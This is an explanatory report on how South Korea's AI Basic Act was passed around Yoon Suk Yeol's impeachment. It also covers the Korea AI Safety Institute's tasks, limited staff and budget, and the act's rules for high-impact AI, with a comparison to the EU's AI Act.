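# The Korea AI Safety Institute and the AI Basic Act under Yoon Suk Yeol

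## How the law was passed and what Yoon's administration contributed

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) is a South Korean state research body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is the country's general law on AI. It provides state support for the AI industry and places duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it. South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, passed the act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

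The institute and the act both date from the end of the presidency of Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor general who took office in May 2022 for the conservative People Power Party. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. The act passed during the suspension, before the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

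Seven months earlier, Yoon had co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) welcomed the British and American safety institutes and announced that South Korea planned one too, as "a node of the global network". He promised to pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity together. He did not promise a law, and an AI bill that his government had backed for more than a year was about to lapse.

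### How a Korean bill becomes law

Ten members of the Assembly can together propose a bill. The government can too (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024, *A Tough Balancing Act*), but ministries often give a draft to friendly members instead, because a government bill must first go through public notice, regulatory review and the cabinet.

The standing committee for the subject takes up the bill, and a subcommittee reviews it in detail. If several bills cover the same subject, the committee can merge them into a text of its own. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then checks the wording and looks for conflicts with other laws, and its members sometimes reopen the substance. If the plenary passes the bill by majority vote, it goes to the government, and the president has 15 days to promulgate or veto it. A law normally takes effect 20 days after promulgation (Andrews, *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts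 another AI governance regulation*), but it can set a later date, as this one did. A bill lapses if it is still pending when the Assembly's four-year term ends.

### The bill that lapsed in 2024

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) traces the act to the first bill, which National Assembly members proposed in July 2020, almost two years before Yoon took office. Park and colleagues list nine AI-related bills from that Assembly by November 2021, and six from the Assembly before it, none of which passed.

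Two of the 2021 bills differed on how strictly to regulate AI, a dispute that was never fully settled. One, from July, devoted nearly three quarters of its length to developing and using the technology. It called only for developers to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy and attached no sanctions. The other, from November, singled out "high-risk AI", meaning AI with a significant impact on lives, safety and fundamental rights, and placed specific duties on developers and operators. The act later defined high-impact AI in nearly the same words.

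In September 2022, Yoon's government announced plans for a framework act on AI as part of its Korea Digital Strategy. A framework act, or basic act, sets principles and institutions and leaves much of the detail to later laws and decrees. On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved a bill that consolidated several pending ones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation* (2023), the bill included a national plan for AI, an AI committee, ethical principles, requirements for high-risk AI, and freedom to develop AI without prior government approval. Critics called this last principle "permit first, regulate later".

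Park and colleagues report that industry objected to the bill's high-risk requirements, while civil society groups objected to its permissive principle. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, also opposed the principle. In a decision of July 2023, sent to the Speaker on 21 August, the commission asked the Assembly to strike it and to add provisions against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the Assembly completely ignored this advice. The science ministry later dropped the permissive clause. Chang and colleagues say it told companies privately that it had "minimally incorporated" the critics' views.

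Chang and colleagues, writing for the digital-rights groups that fought the bill, say the ministry was "effectively leading" its content. This is an opponent's account, but it has some support, because in April 2023 the ministry replied to an opinion paper that the groups had addressed to the Assembly's science committee.

The ministry kept pressing for the bill. In April 2024 it convened a panel of legal experts, some of whom wanted the Assembly to pass it before the session ended so that companies would know what rules they were investing under, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. Chang and colleagues add that the ministry cited the coming Seoul summit as a reason to act quickly. The bill had still not passed by the summit, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024)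 wrote that the lack of a law cast doubt on Yoon's commitment to making the country a top-three AI power. That criticism is a little harsh, since his party was in the minority in that Assembly and could not have passed the bill alone.

### Nineteen bills become one

Opposition parties kept their majority in the National Assembly in the April 2024 election, winning 192 of the 300 seats. Legislators from both sides introduced AI bills almost as soon as the new Assembly opened. Every member of the People Power Party signed Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which Chang and colleagues treat as effectively the government's. It left out "permit first, regulate later" but, they say, otherwise differed little from the 2023 text.

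The science committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024 and merged 19 bills after only two subcommittee meetings. It unanimously approved the merged bill on 26 November, according to *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Yulchon.

The merged text was not simply the government's. Chang and colleagues, who had no reason to flatter it, credit it with several improvements on Jung's bill:

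- a definition of affected persons, people whose life, safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects, whether or not they use it
- a principle that affected persons should get a meaningful explanation of an AI decision where this is feasible
- a power for the science ministry to investigate violations and order corrections
- stronger duties to label the output of generative AI.

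They also found a new fault in it, an exemption for AI used in defence or national security. The merged bill still did not ban any AI system outright. The government had resisted bans, arguing that only the European Union had them and that they could hold back the industry.

A member of the opposition Democratic Party introduced the groups' alternative bill to the Assembly as a petition on 3 December, and Yoon declared martial law that night.

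### The bill during the crisis

| Date | The act | The presidency |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Science committee approves the merged bill | Yoon in office |
| 3 December | Bill awaits the judiciary committee | Yoon declares martial law |
| 14 December | | Assembly impeaches Yoon; Prime Minister Han Duck-soo becomes acting president |
| 17 December | Judiciary committee approves the bill | Han acting |
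| 26 December | Plenary passes the bill | Han acting |
| 27 December | | Assembly impeaches Han; Deputy Prime Minister Choi Sang-mok takes over |
| 10 January 2025 | Bill goes to the acting president | Choi acting |
| 15 January | | Investigators arrest Yoon |
| 21 January | Government promulgates the act | Choi acting |
| 22 January 2026 | Act takes effect | Lee Jae-myung, president since June 2025 |

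For a week or two it was unclear whether the act would pass. On 11 December the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that it "needs to be passed quickly for the country" and that "the procedures are almost complete" (Asia Business Daily, *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim*, 2024).

The judiciary committee took up the bill six days later, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes objections from both main parties. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party attacked the defence exemption because it left the definition of exempt AI to a presidential decree, which he thought could exclude almost anything. He also pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during "the recent insurrection". Yoo answered that the act should go ahead as a basic law and that defence could have its own law if needed. Park Jun-tae, from Yoon's party, objected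 to the ministry's new power to investigate because it had not been in the original bills.

The sharpest clash was between two ministries. A culture ministry official asked for a clause requiring developers to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI, which copyright holders had long wanted. Kim Hyun, another Democratic Party member, called this "unacceptable". Yoo, a minister appointed by Yoon, agreed with her and said that Han had settled the matter that morning. Kim and Yoo were defending the same text three days after her party, then in opposition, had led the vote to impeach Yoon.

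The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* (2024). At the same sitting it repealed a ten-year-old law on mobile phone subsidies and passed a few education bills. It impeached Han the next day.

CSET's translation of the official text, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the act as number 20676, with an enactment date of 21 January 2025 and an effective date of 22 January 2026. The enactment date is the date of promulgation, which is why some English accounts say that the act "passed" in January 2025. Accounts that give June 2025 for its passage or July 2026 as its effective date are wrong.

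The bill survived partly because the parties had finished negotiating it by 3 December. The responsible committee had unanimously approved a single text, which needed only a legal check and a plenary vote. Both big parties had bills of their own in the merger, so passing it would not be a victory for just one of them. The science ministry had wanted a law since 2022. Chang and colleagues, who disapprove of the consensus, describe a government, ruling and opposition parties and major newspapers that all agreed on the need to make the AI industry more competitive. The parties also presented the act as "legislation for people's livelihood", which was useful when politicians had to show that the Assembly could still do routine work.

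A veto was the last thing that could have stopped the bill. Yoon had vetoed more than twenty opposition bills, but his own ministry had asked for this one. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed in January 2025, saw no reason for the acting president to veto it.

The crisis probably did not reduce scrutiny of the bill much either. The two subcommittee meetings that critics complain about took place before martial law. The debate on 17 December included real objections, but Yoo responded to the main one by leaving it for later legislation, and the exemption stayed in.

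### How far it was Yoon's law

The best evidence for calling it Yoon's law is the National AI Committee. In April 2024, while announcing a programme for AI and semiconductors, Yoon said that he would set it up under his direct supervision. He opened it on 26 September at the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists the president as chair, thirty members from outside government, ten at ministerial level, and two senior officials from the president's staff. The committee had subcommittees for law and regulation and for safety and trust.

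On the same day, Park Sang-wook, Yoon's senior secretary for science, said the government would open the safety institute in November and push for the act "within this year", according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The institute opened and the act passed on schedule. The act also gave the committee (Article 7) and the institute (Article 12) a legal basis, so a later president could not abolish the committee without going back to the Assembly.

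However, the consolidated bill of February 2023 had included a national committee before Yoon's announcement. The Assembly also held its public hearing two days before Park spoke, so his deadline did not prompt it to start.

Yoon said little about the act. At the committee's launch, he presented law as one tool of industrial policy. Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* quotes him promising strategies that would cover "laws and systems" as well as research and infrastructure, with the aim of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers by 2027. On regulation, he said he wanted to reform copyright and privacy rules so that they would protect core values without obstructing innovation.

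Yoo, who steered the bill through its last stages, described it in much the same way. When it passed, he called it "a crucial milestone for Korea" that would resolve "corporate uncertainty" and stimulate large-scale investment, as quoted by Andrews. Article 1 of the act, however, lists the protection of human rights and dignity first, then quality of life, and national competitiveness last.

The case against crediting Yoon's administration with the law is partly that Assembly members proposed all 19 bills, and that the first attempts date from the presidency of his predecessor, Moon Jae-in. But a ministry can write a bill that members then sign, and Jung's bill looks very much like an example. The additions made in committee are stronger evidence. They included the ministry's power to investigate violations, which a member of Yoon's own party objected to. A government that had controlled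 the Assembly would probably have passed something closer to Jung's bill, with weaker enforcement and no mention of affected persons.

Opposition parties held almost two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, so nothing could pass without them. Yoon was in power for only the first of the three votes that produced the act, and he was under arrest when Choi's government promulgated it. The 260 members who voted for it were far more than the two thirds needed to override a veto.

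Yoon's science ministry largely drafted the act, and an Assembly controlled by his opponents amended and passed it. Yoon's personal contribution was mainly the two bodies he announced in the spring of 2024. In September 2025 the government of Lee Jae-myung, a former leader of the Democratic Party, replaced the committee with a National AI Strategy Committee that had wider powers, the journalist Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*. An amendment of January 2026 wrote the new name into Article 7.

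## The Korea AI Safety Institute: its tasks, powers and resources

An AI safety institute is a state research body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises its government about them. Britain opened the first one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks.

An AI safety institute differs from a regulator, which can license products, give orders and fine companies. It also differs from a standards body, which writes technical specifications, usually by agreement among companies and experts, and does not normally test particular models. A university laboratory might run the same tests as a safety institute, but it chooses its own questions and has no official role in advising a government. In practice these categories overlap, since the American institute is part of the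 US standards agency and the Korean one is part of a laboratory.

### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

On 22 May 2024, after the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit, science minister Lee Jong-ho told reporters that the institute Yoon had promised would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). This probably saved time, because ETRI already had researchers, a payroll and a legal identity, and the government did not have to wait for the Assembly to create a new body.

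The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul, though ETRI has its headquarters in Daejeon. It has three sections, for policy and external cooperation, evaluation, and research. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Are Not a Regulatory Agency* (2024). Britain's institute already had about 130 staff.

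The institute's director is Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. According to his biography in Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, he has worked in security and digital ethics for three decades and contributed to the AI Basic Act. At the institute's opening, he said he hoped the act would pass.

At the ceremony, twenty-four companies, universities and research institutes formed a consortium around the institute and agreed to work together on research, policy and evaluation. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) names Naver, KT and Kakao among the companies, and Seoul National University and KAIST among the universities.

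South Korea joined the international network of AI safety institutes a week before its own institute formally opened. Kim attended the network's launch in San Francisco, where the United States became chair. South Korea also promised to sign cooperation agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan.

### What Article 12 added

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which the Assembly passed a month after the institute opened, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and gives it these tasks:

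- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on safety policy
- research on criteria and methods for evaluating safety
- research on safety technology and standards
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for the safety duties that Article 32 places on the largest models
- other safety projects that a presidential decree may add.

The article also allows the government to fund this work, but it gives the institute no power to demand models, documents or answers from anyone. The science ministry is responsible for enforcement, so the institute has only a supporting role, even in its task under Article 32.

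The institute's legal basis is also limited. The minister "may" operate an institute but does not have to, and the article does not make the institute a legal entity separate from ETRI. The article took effect with the rest of the act in January 2026, so the institute was an administrative arrangement for its first 14 months.

### Should it have the powers of a regulator?

Kim told reporters at the opening that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". Two years later, he told Kim Dong-won in an interview for the news site ZDNet Korea that the institute neither licenses releases nor stops them (*AI Risks Are Only Beginning*, 2026). It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

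The main argument for this choice is that companies are more likely to show an unfinished model, or admit a fault, to people who cannot fine them. An institute with eight staff could also hardly have run a licensing system in 2024. Kim offered companies help abroad in return for their cooperation. The Korea Times reported that he had already talked to European officials about making things easier for Korean firms under European rules. By November 2026 he wanted other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

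The main argument against it is that the institute cannot count on access to companies. Kim told Kim Dong-won that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, and that it needs to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The institute can still test models that are already on the market. Jung Hyun-jung's *AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too* (2026), based on a visit for the newspaper Electronic Times, describes work on recent Korean and foreign models. But by the time a model is on the market, users already have access to any dangerous function the tests find.

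Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that Britain's institute, like Korea's, has no legal power to compel access. It relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and they think this arrangement has come under threat. Developers still give it models before release, and they have reason to, since it has more than 100 technical staff and Britain works closely with the US government on testing. The Korean institute has much less to offer an American developer, so it will probably get less access through goodwill.

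Critics also object to the institute's dependence on the science ministry and on ETRI. The ministry funds the institute and also runs the state programme to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The institute evaluated the safety of that programme. This is a conflict of interest even if the ministry never interferes, because a bad result would embarrass the ministry that funds the institute. Kakao presents a milder version of the problem, since it is a founding member of the consortium and the institute has also assessed its AI.

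Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, wants to amend the act to make the institute legally independent, with control over its own hiring and budget. But independence alone would not give the institute access to developers. Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine others proposed a bill on 3 August 2026 that goes further. It would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, according to Ahn Se-jun's *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Output Labels* (2026). In August it was one of nine recent bills to amend the act.

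The institute could remain an adviser and still have a right to test the largest models before their release in South Korea. This seems a better reform than licensing. However, a foreign developer could respond by delaying its Korean release, and a government keen to have the newest models might then give way.

### What the institute has produced

The evaluations Kim listed in the November 2026 interview include tests of the state's foundation models, checks for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use, and joint research with Singapore on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. He gave no results for these, so it is hard for outsiders to know how demanding the tests were or whether any model changed because of them. The American institute publishes test results, and in July 2026 it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese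 company Z.ai.

The Korean evaluators run a model themselves and check whether it will help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information, or let a user get around its safeguards. A model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad does not guarantee that it will behave safely in South Korea. This is perhaps the best reason for the country to do its own testing. In 2024, the institute agreed to work with Japan and Singapore to study the problem.

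Agents need a different kind of test, because a fixed list of questions shows what a model will answer but not what it will do when it has tools. Kim wants evaluators to watch an agent work through a whole task in a virtual environment. In a cyberattack test, the agent would have to find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target, whereas an older test might have posed a single security puzzle. Such tests take longer and need many repeated runs, so they use a lot of computing power.

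#### The workshop with US agencies

From 26 to 29 January 2026, starting four days after the act took effect, the institute hosted a workshop on how AI could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The US State Department convened the workshop. Korea AISI's *Korea AISI and US Experts Discuss AI Security in the CBRN Field* (2026) reports about 30 participants from the institute and 11 from the United States, including staff of the American safety institute and of two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest. The workshop followed one at Livermore in August 2025.

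The Korean side presented its "AI Risk Mapping", a method for systematically identifying and ordering emerging risks to support national security. It also presented research on testing agents in sealed-off environments, generating dangerous test questions automatically, and building software to run such tests at scale. The American laboratories led sessions on AI in chemical and biological research, with case studies. Participants gave most attention to biology.

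Korea AISI hosted the workshop, and its summary omits how any model performed and which risks rank highest on the risk map. The workshop is therefore better evidence of the institute's contacts than of its findings. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of the ways a model could help someone make a weapon would itself help them.

#### The forecast reports

The institute has published a forecast report every quarter since August 2025. For the fifth, it analysed news coverage from May to July 2026 as a network of keywords. Networks of this kind usually link two words when they appear in the same article. The institute then ranked the keywords by three measures:

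- weighted degree, the total strength of a word's links
- eigenvector centrality, which gives more credit for links to words that are themselves well connected
- betweenness centrality, which is high for words that lie on the shortest paths between other words.

A group of experts used the results to write three scenarios. In the first, the network of safety institutes becomes the centre of international cooperation. In the second, the leading companies compete to make agents safe. In the third, AI safety merges with national security, and export controls and checks before release become more important.

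"AISI", meaning AI safety institutes in general, ranked first on all three measures, followed by the American developer Anthropic. Korea AISI's *Fifth AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) interprets this as a sign that attention is moving to the institutions that carry out AI safety, but warns that the rankings reflect what the institute chooses to monitor. The warning is important because a safety institute that follows news about safety institutes is likely to find them prominent. The scenarios can all come true together, and the announcement gives no probabilities for them, so it would be difficult to show later that the forecast was wrong. The reports are more useful as a digest of the debate than as forecasts.

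The international work has produced a more concrete result, the network's first guidance on best practice in evaluation. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed the guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). South Korea is one of the network's ten members.

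On 12 November 2026 the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers from the public who report AI faults and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies. In early 2027 it plans to open a website where anyone can submit complaints.

### Six evaluators, and a ratio of 224 to one

In late September 2026 the Korean press reported that the institute had six people to evaluate AI, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The count comes from Lee Jeong-heon's office, which used data from the ministry and the institute. *Korea Has Only Six Safety Evaluators* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) explains that the office counted six because one of the evaluation section's seven staff worked on law and norms instead of testing models.

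The figure of 200 for Britain covers the entire staff of its institute, but Edaily's *AI Safety Evaluators: 200 in Britain, 34 in the US* (2026) calls them all evaluators in its headline. According to Jung Jong-oh's *Policies That Are Just Right* (2026), Lee made much the same comparison at a parliamentary audit on 20 October.

| Country | Staff | What the number covers | Budget for 2026, in billion won |
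|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical staff of the evaluation section | 8.9 |
| Britain | About 200 | Whole institute, including more than 100 technical staff | About 121.6 |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | "Related" staff | About 23.2 |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 this year and 200 later | Not specified | More than 80, after a supplementary budget |

It is fairer to compare the British total with the Korean total. About 30 of the institute's researchers attended the January workshop, which suggests that it had reached the size planned in 2024. On that basis, the British institute has about seven times the staff and 14 times the money. If the American figure of 34 is also a total, the Korean institute has nearly as many staff as the American one. Its shortage is worst in evaluation, which most needs technical staff, though some people in its research section presumably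 help with that work too.

The institute is also limited by its equipment. It uses five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rents two of the servers from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to properly test the largest models or models without safeguards. Britain's institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

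These limits make one of Kim's ambitions look distant. He told Kim Dong-won for *Britain Leads in AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) that South Korea would volunteer if the United States and China ever need a third country to evaluate their models. This is still only a concept, and both governments would have to trust South Korea's results.

Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party member of the science committee, took the ratio of 224 to one from the ministry's draft budget for 2027, and it measures something much broader. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure 224-fold* that the ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, which covers models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust. The smaller sum is not the institute's budget, because it covers evaluation, attempts to break models' safeguards,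 work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

The ratio was 36 to one in 2024. It has risen since because safety spending grew by 36% in the draft budget for 2027, while the spending it is compared with grew by 116%. One project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio would be about 84 to one. Some of those servers could also run safety tests if the institute had the kind of access its British counterpart has. Even so, safety gets 0.3% of the ministry's budget, and no reasonable way of classifying the items would make that a large share.

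Nobody seems to have disputed the figures, which came from the ministry and the institute. Kim told Kim Dong-won that Britain was ahead in evaluation and that the institute was building capacity to catch up. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had set out his general position on 16 September, before either figure appeared. According to Ahn Se-jun's *AI Needs 'Speed Responsibility', Not 'Speed Control'* (2026), he wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down but also needed brakes that worked.

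At the 6 October audit where Lee Ju-hee presented her ratio, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December (Edaily, *Science Ministry to Announce Safety Measures in December*, 2026). Lee also asked why the draft budget left out money for a new centre at the state internet agency that would look for weaknesses AI could exploit. Bae blamed tight finances and said he would try to secure the money with the Assembly's help (Ahn and Seo, *Budget for AI Hacking Centre Left Out*, 2026). He was answering about the internet agency and did not promise the institute more evaluators.

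## High-impact AI and high-performance AI: risk defined by use and by computing power

The AI Basic Act identifies risky AI in two ways. It classifies a system as high-impact based on what people use it for, so a small program that ranks job applicants may qualify. High-performance status depends largely on how much computing went into training a model, regardless of its use. Article 32 sets out the duties for high-performance AI, and Articles 33 to 35 set out those for high-impact AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can belong to both categories, in which case its operator has both sets of duties.

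### The test for high-impact AI

A system is high-impact AI if it meets two conditions. Someone must use it in an area that Article 2 lists, and it must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The ten areas in CSET's translation fall roughly into four groups:

- essential services and dangerous facilities: energy supply, drinking water, nuclear materials and plants, and transport
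- health: the provision of health care, and the development and use of medical devices
- public authority: the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests, and decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as whether they qualify for something
- judgments about individuals: decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments, and the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

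The Act lets the government add areas by presidential decree, but the Enforcement Decree added none. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this as reluctance to expand oversight.

A company's industry does not affect whether its AI counts as high-impact. In a column for the news site iNews24, *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"* (2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker that uses AI to select job applicants. Its system falls in the act's hiring area. The words "such as" also allow the act to cover uses it does not name, and Lee thinks these could include staff evaluations, promotions and insurance underwriting.

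Under the science ministry's guideline, the second condition depends on how far the risk extends, how serious and frequent it is, what would happen if the system failed, and how much a person actually intervenes. Lee contrasts a tool that corrects spelling in applicants' CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the second in effect decides who is rejected.

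The government has described the category more narrowly than the act defines it. When the act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) described high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors and reported the government's view that no service in South Korea yet qualified. Self-driving cars with no human ready to take over might qualify later. But the definition in Article 2 does not mention full automation, and the guideline treats human involvement as a matter of degree. If the ministry keeps to the narrow description, many hiring and lending systems will escape the duties simply because an employee signs off on the result.

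### What operators must do

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether its system is high-impact AI before offering it. An operator that cannot decide may ask the science minister for confirmation, and must include a description of the product and an outline of its training data. The ministry accepts these requests online but tells operators to reach their own conclusion first. Its support desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

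A September 2025 draft of the Enforcement Decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with extensions for complex cases, and let operators ask for a second ruling. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from an American technology think tank, notes that neither the act nor the draft said whether an operator must repeat its check after a major update. Such an update can turn a tool that assists a decision into one that effectively makes it. Lee advises companies to write down their reasons even when they conclude the act does not cover them, since otherwise they cannot prove they checked.

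If the system does qualify, Article 34 requires the operator to:

1. draw up and run a plan for managing risks
2. prepare to explain the system's results, as far as is feasible
3. draw up and run a plan to protect users
4. have people supervise the system
5. keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and trustworthy.

According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Cooley, the explanation must cover the result, the main criteria and principles behind it, and an outline of the training data. The 2025 draft decree also required operators to publish the main points of their plans, except trade secrets, and to keep the documents for five years.

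Article 35 requires operators to "make efforts" to assess the impact of high-impact AI on fundamental rights before putting it into a product or service. Under the draft decree, an assessment had to identify the groups and rights affected, the likely effects and ways to reduce them, and the operator could do it in-house. This is a weaker version of what the National Human Rights Commission had asked for in 2023. The commercial incentive to do an assessment is stronger, because public bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

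The minister also has limited power to enforce the self-review. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, lists the violations that the minister may investigate and order an operator to correct. The list includes breaches of Article 34 but not of Articles 33 or 35. An operator that never checks its system therefore risks an order only if the system turns out to be high-impact AI and lacks the Article 34 measures.

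ITIF objects to all three articles because a company could complete all the required paperwork and still run an unfair or unreliable system. It wants each ministry to set measurable results for AI in its own field, and the national measurement institute to design tests for them. For lending, a ministry might limit how often a system rejects people who would have repaid. This would measure harm better, but people would have to agree on the limit and run the tests, and the testers would want much of the documentation that Article 34 already requires.

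### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. Article 2 names loan assessment, so the system is in a listed area. If a low score usually means a refusal, the system probably meets the second condition too. It is harder to say who has the duties.

These obligations fall on AI business operators. The law firm Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) divides these operators into those that develop and provide AI and those that use a developer's AI to offer AI products or services.

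If the bank buys its scoring system, the software company is clearly a developer. The bank fits the second definition fairly well, because it uses another company's AI in a service for its customers. Lee advises such companies to secure a contractual right to see the developer's conclusion on whether the system is high-impact, along with the supporting documents. The bank may have to prove that someone fulfilled a duty even when the supplier did the work.

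If the bank builds the same system itself, it might have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, explained the problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, according to Kim Dong-won's *How Far Does High-Impact AI Go?* (2026). The bank provides loans to its customers but provides AI to nobody, so it could argue that it is not a developer under the act. It could also argue that it is not the second kind of operator. Applicants who do not know that AI assessed them are less likely to challenge a refusal.

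Kang said only that the act's wording allows the argument that such a bank is exempt, and that the government should rule out that reading. Under it, an applicant would, oddly, lose protection merely because the bank wrote its own software. This fits badly with the act's concern for affected persons, but the definition of affected persons does not make the bank an operator. An amendment covering businesses that use their own AI to make decisions about other people would be cleaner than a guideline.

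A bank employee might make the final decision after seeing the score. Lee doubts that this takes the system out of the category if the employee simply copies the AI's ranking. A screen with only an approval button might be evidence that the review was a formality. Kang says it would be necessary to find out how much the score influenced the outcome, and wants clearer criteria for this. The bank could count how often its employees overrule the score, but a low number might just mean that the score is good. It would be more useful to ask whether employees have time to look at each case and whether they have information that the model lacked.

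### The dispute over "significant"

Companies have had trouble applying the test. Cho Byeo-ri reports in *"Interpretive Gaps" Throughout the AI Basic Act* (2026), written for Electronic Times, that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the act by late September 2026, and that 117 of them, about a quarter, concerned high-impact status. Only transparency drew more queries, with 212. The count is evidence of uncertainty, though companies that find the rule easy have no reason to contact the desk.

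The word "significant" causes much of the difficulty. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people with different points of view can disagree about whether an effect is significant. Seon wants the criteria in the act itself or in a binding decree, so that companies can predict the result. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, made a similar complaint to Financial News (2026): "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." Choi's main example was the definition of high-impact AI.

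The high-impact category covers loan assessment and hiring, but Kang finds it unclear whether it also covers setting insurance premiums, trading shares automatically or making other decisions about staff. Kang wants companies to know in advance which uses are included, but does not want to include all of them. Some companies are already considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact AI.

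Under a more exact rule, such as one covering only loans above a certain sum, lenders would know when the act applied, but they could use AI to refuse small loans without safeguards. Seon's proposal is more sensible because it would keep a general standard while giving the criteria legal force. The ministry's guideline already contains reasonable criteria, but it does not bind the courts.

### Comparison with the European Union

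The EU's AI Act also regulates AI by use, and its high-risk systems resemble South Korea's high-impact AI. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the provider of a high-risk system in the EU must manage risks, govern its data, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance once the system is on the market. Most of these duties have counterparts in Article 34 of the AI Basic Act.

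The main difference is that the EU also bans some uses of AI, while the Korean act has no such bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places among the banned uses, though the EU allows narrow exceptions. South Korea's act treats biometric analysis for investigations and arrests as a listed area, so police use can be lawful if the operator meets its duties. DLA Piper notes that conduct already illegal under other laws, such as breaches of privacy, remains illegal when done with AI.

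South Korea brought its duties into force faster than the EU. Its rules for high-impact AI all took effect on one day in January 2026, while the EU introduced its act in stages and then revised the schedule for several of the duties on high-risk AI.

The European and Korean laws both have some rules based on uses and others based on technical thresholds, though Jie describes the European law as based on uses and the Korean one as based on thresholds. Since August 2025, the EU has had extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. South Korean officials called their safety duties for the most advanced models a world first, which is true only if the EU is left out because it is not a country.

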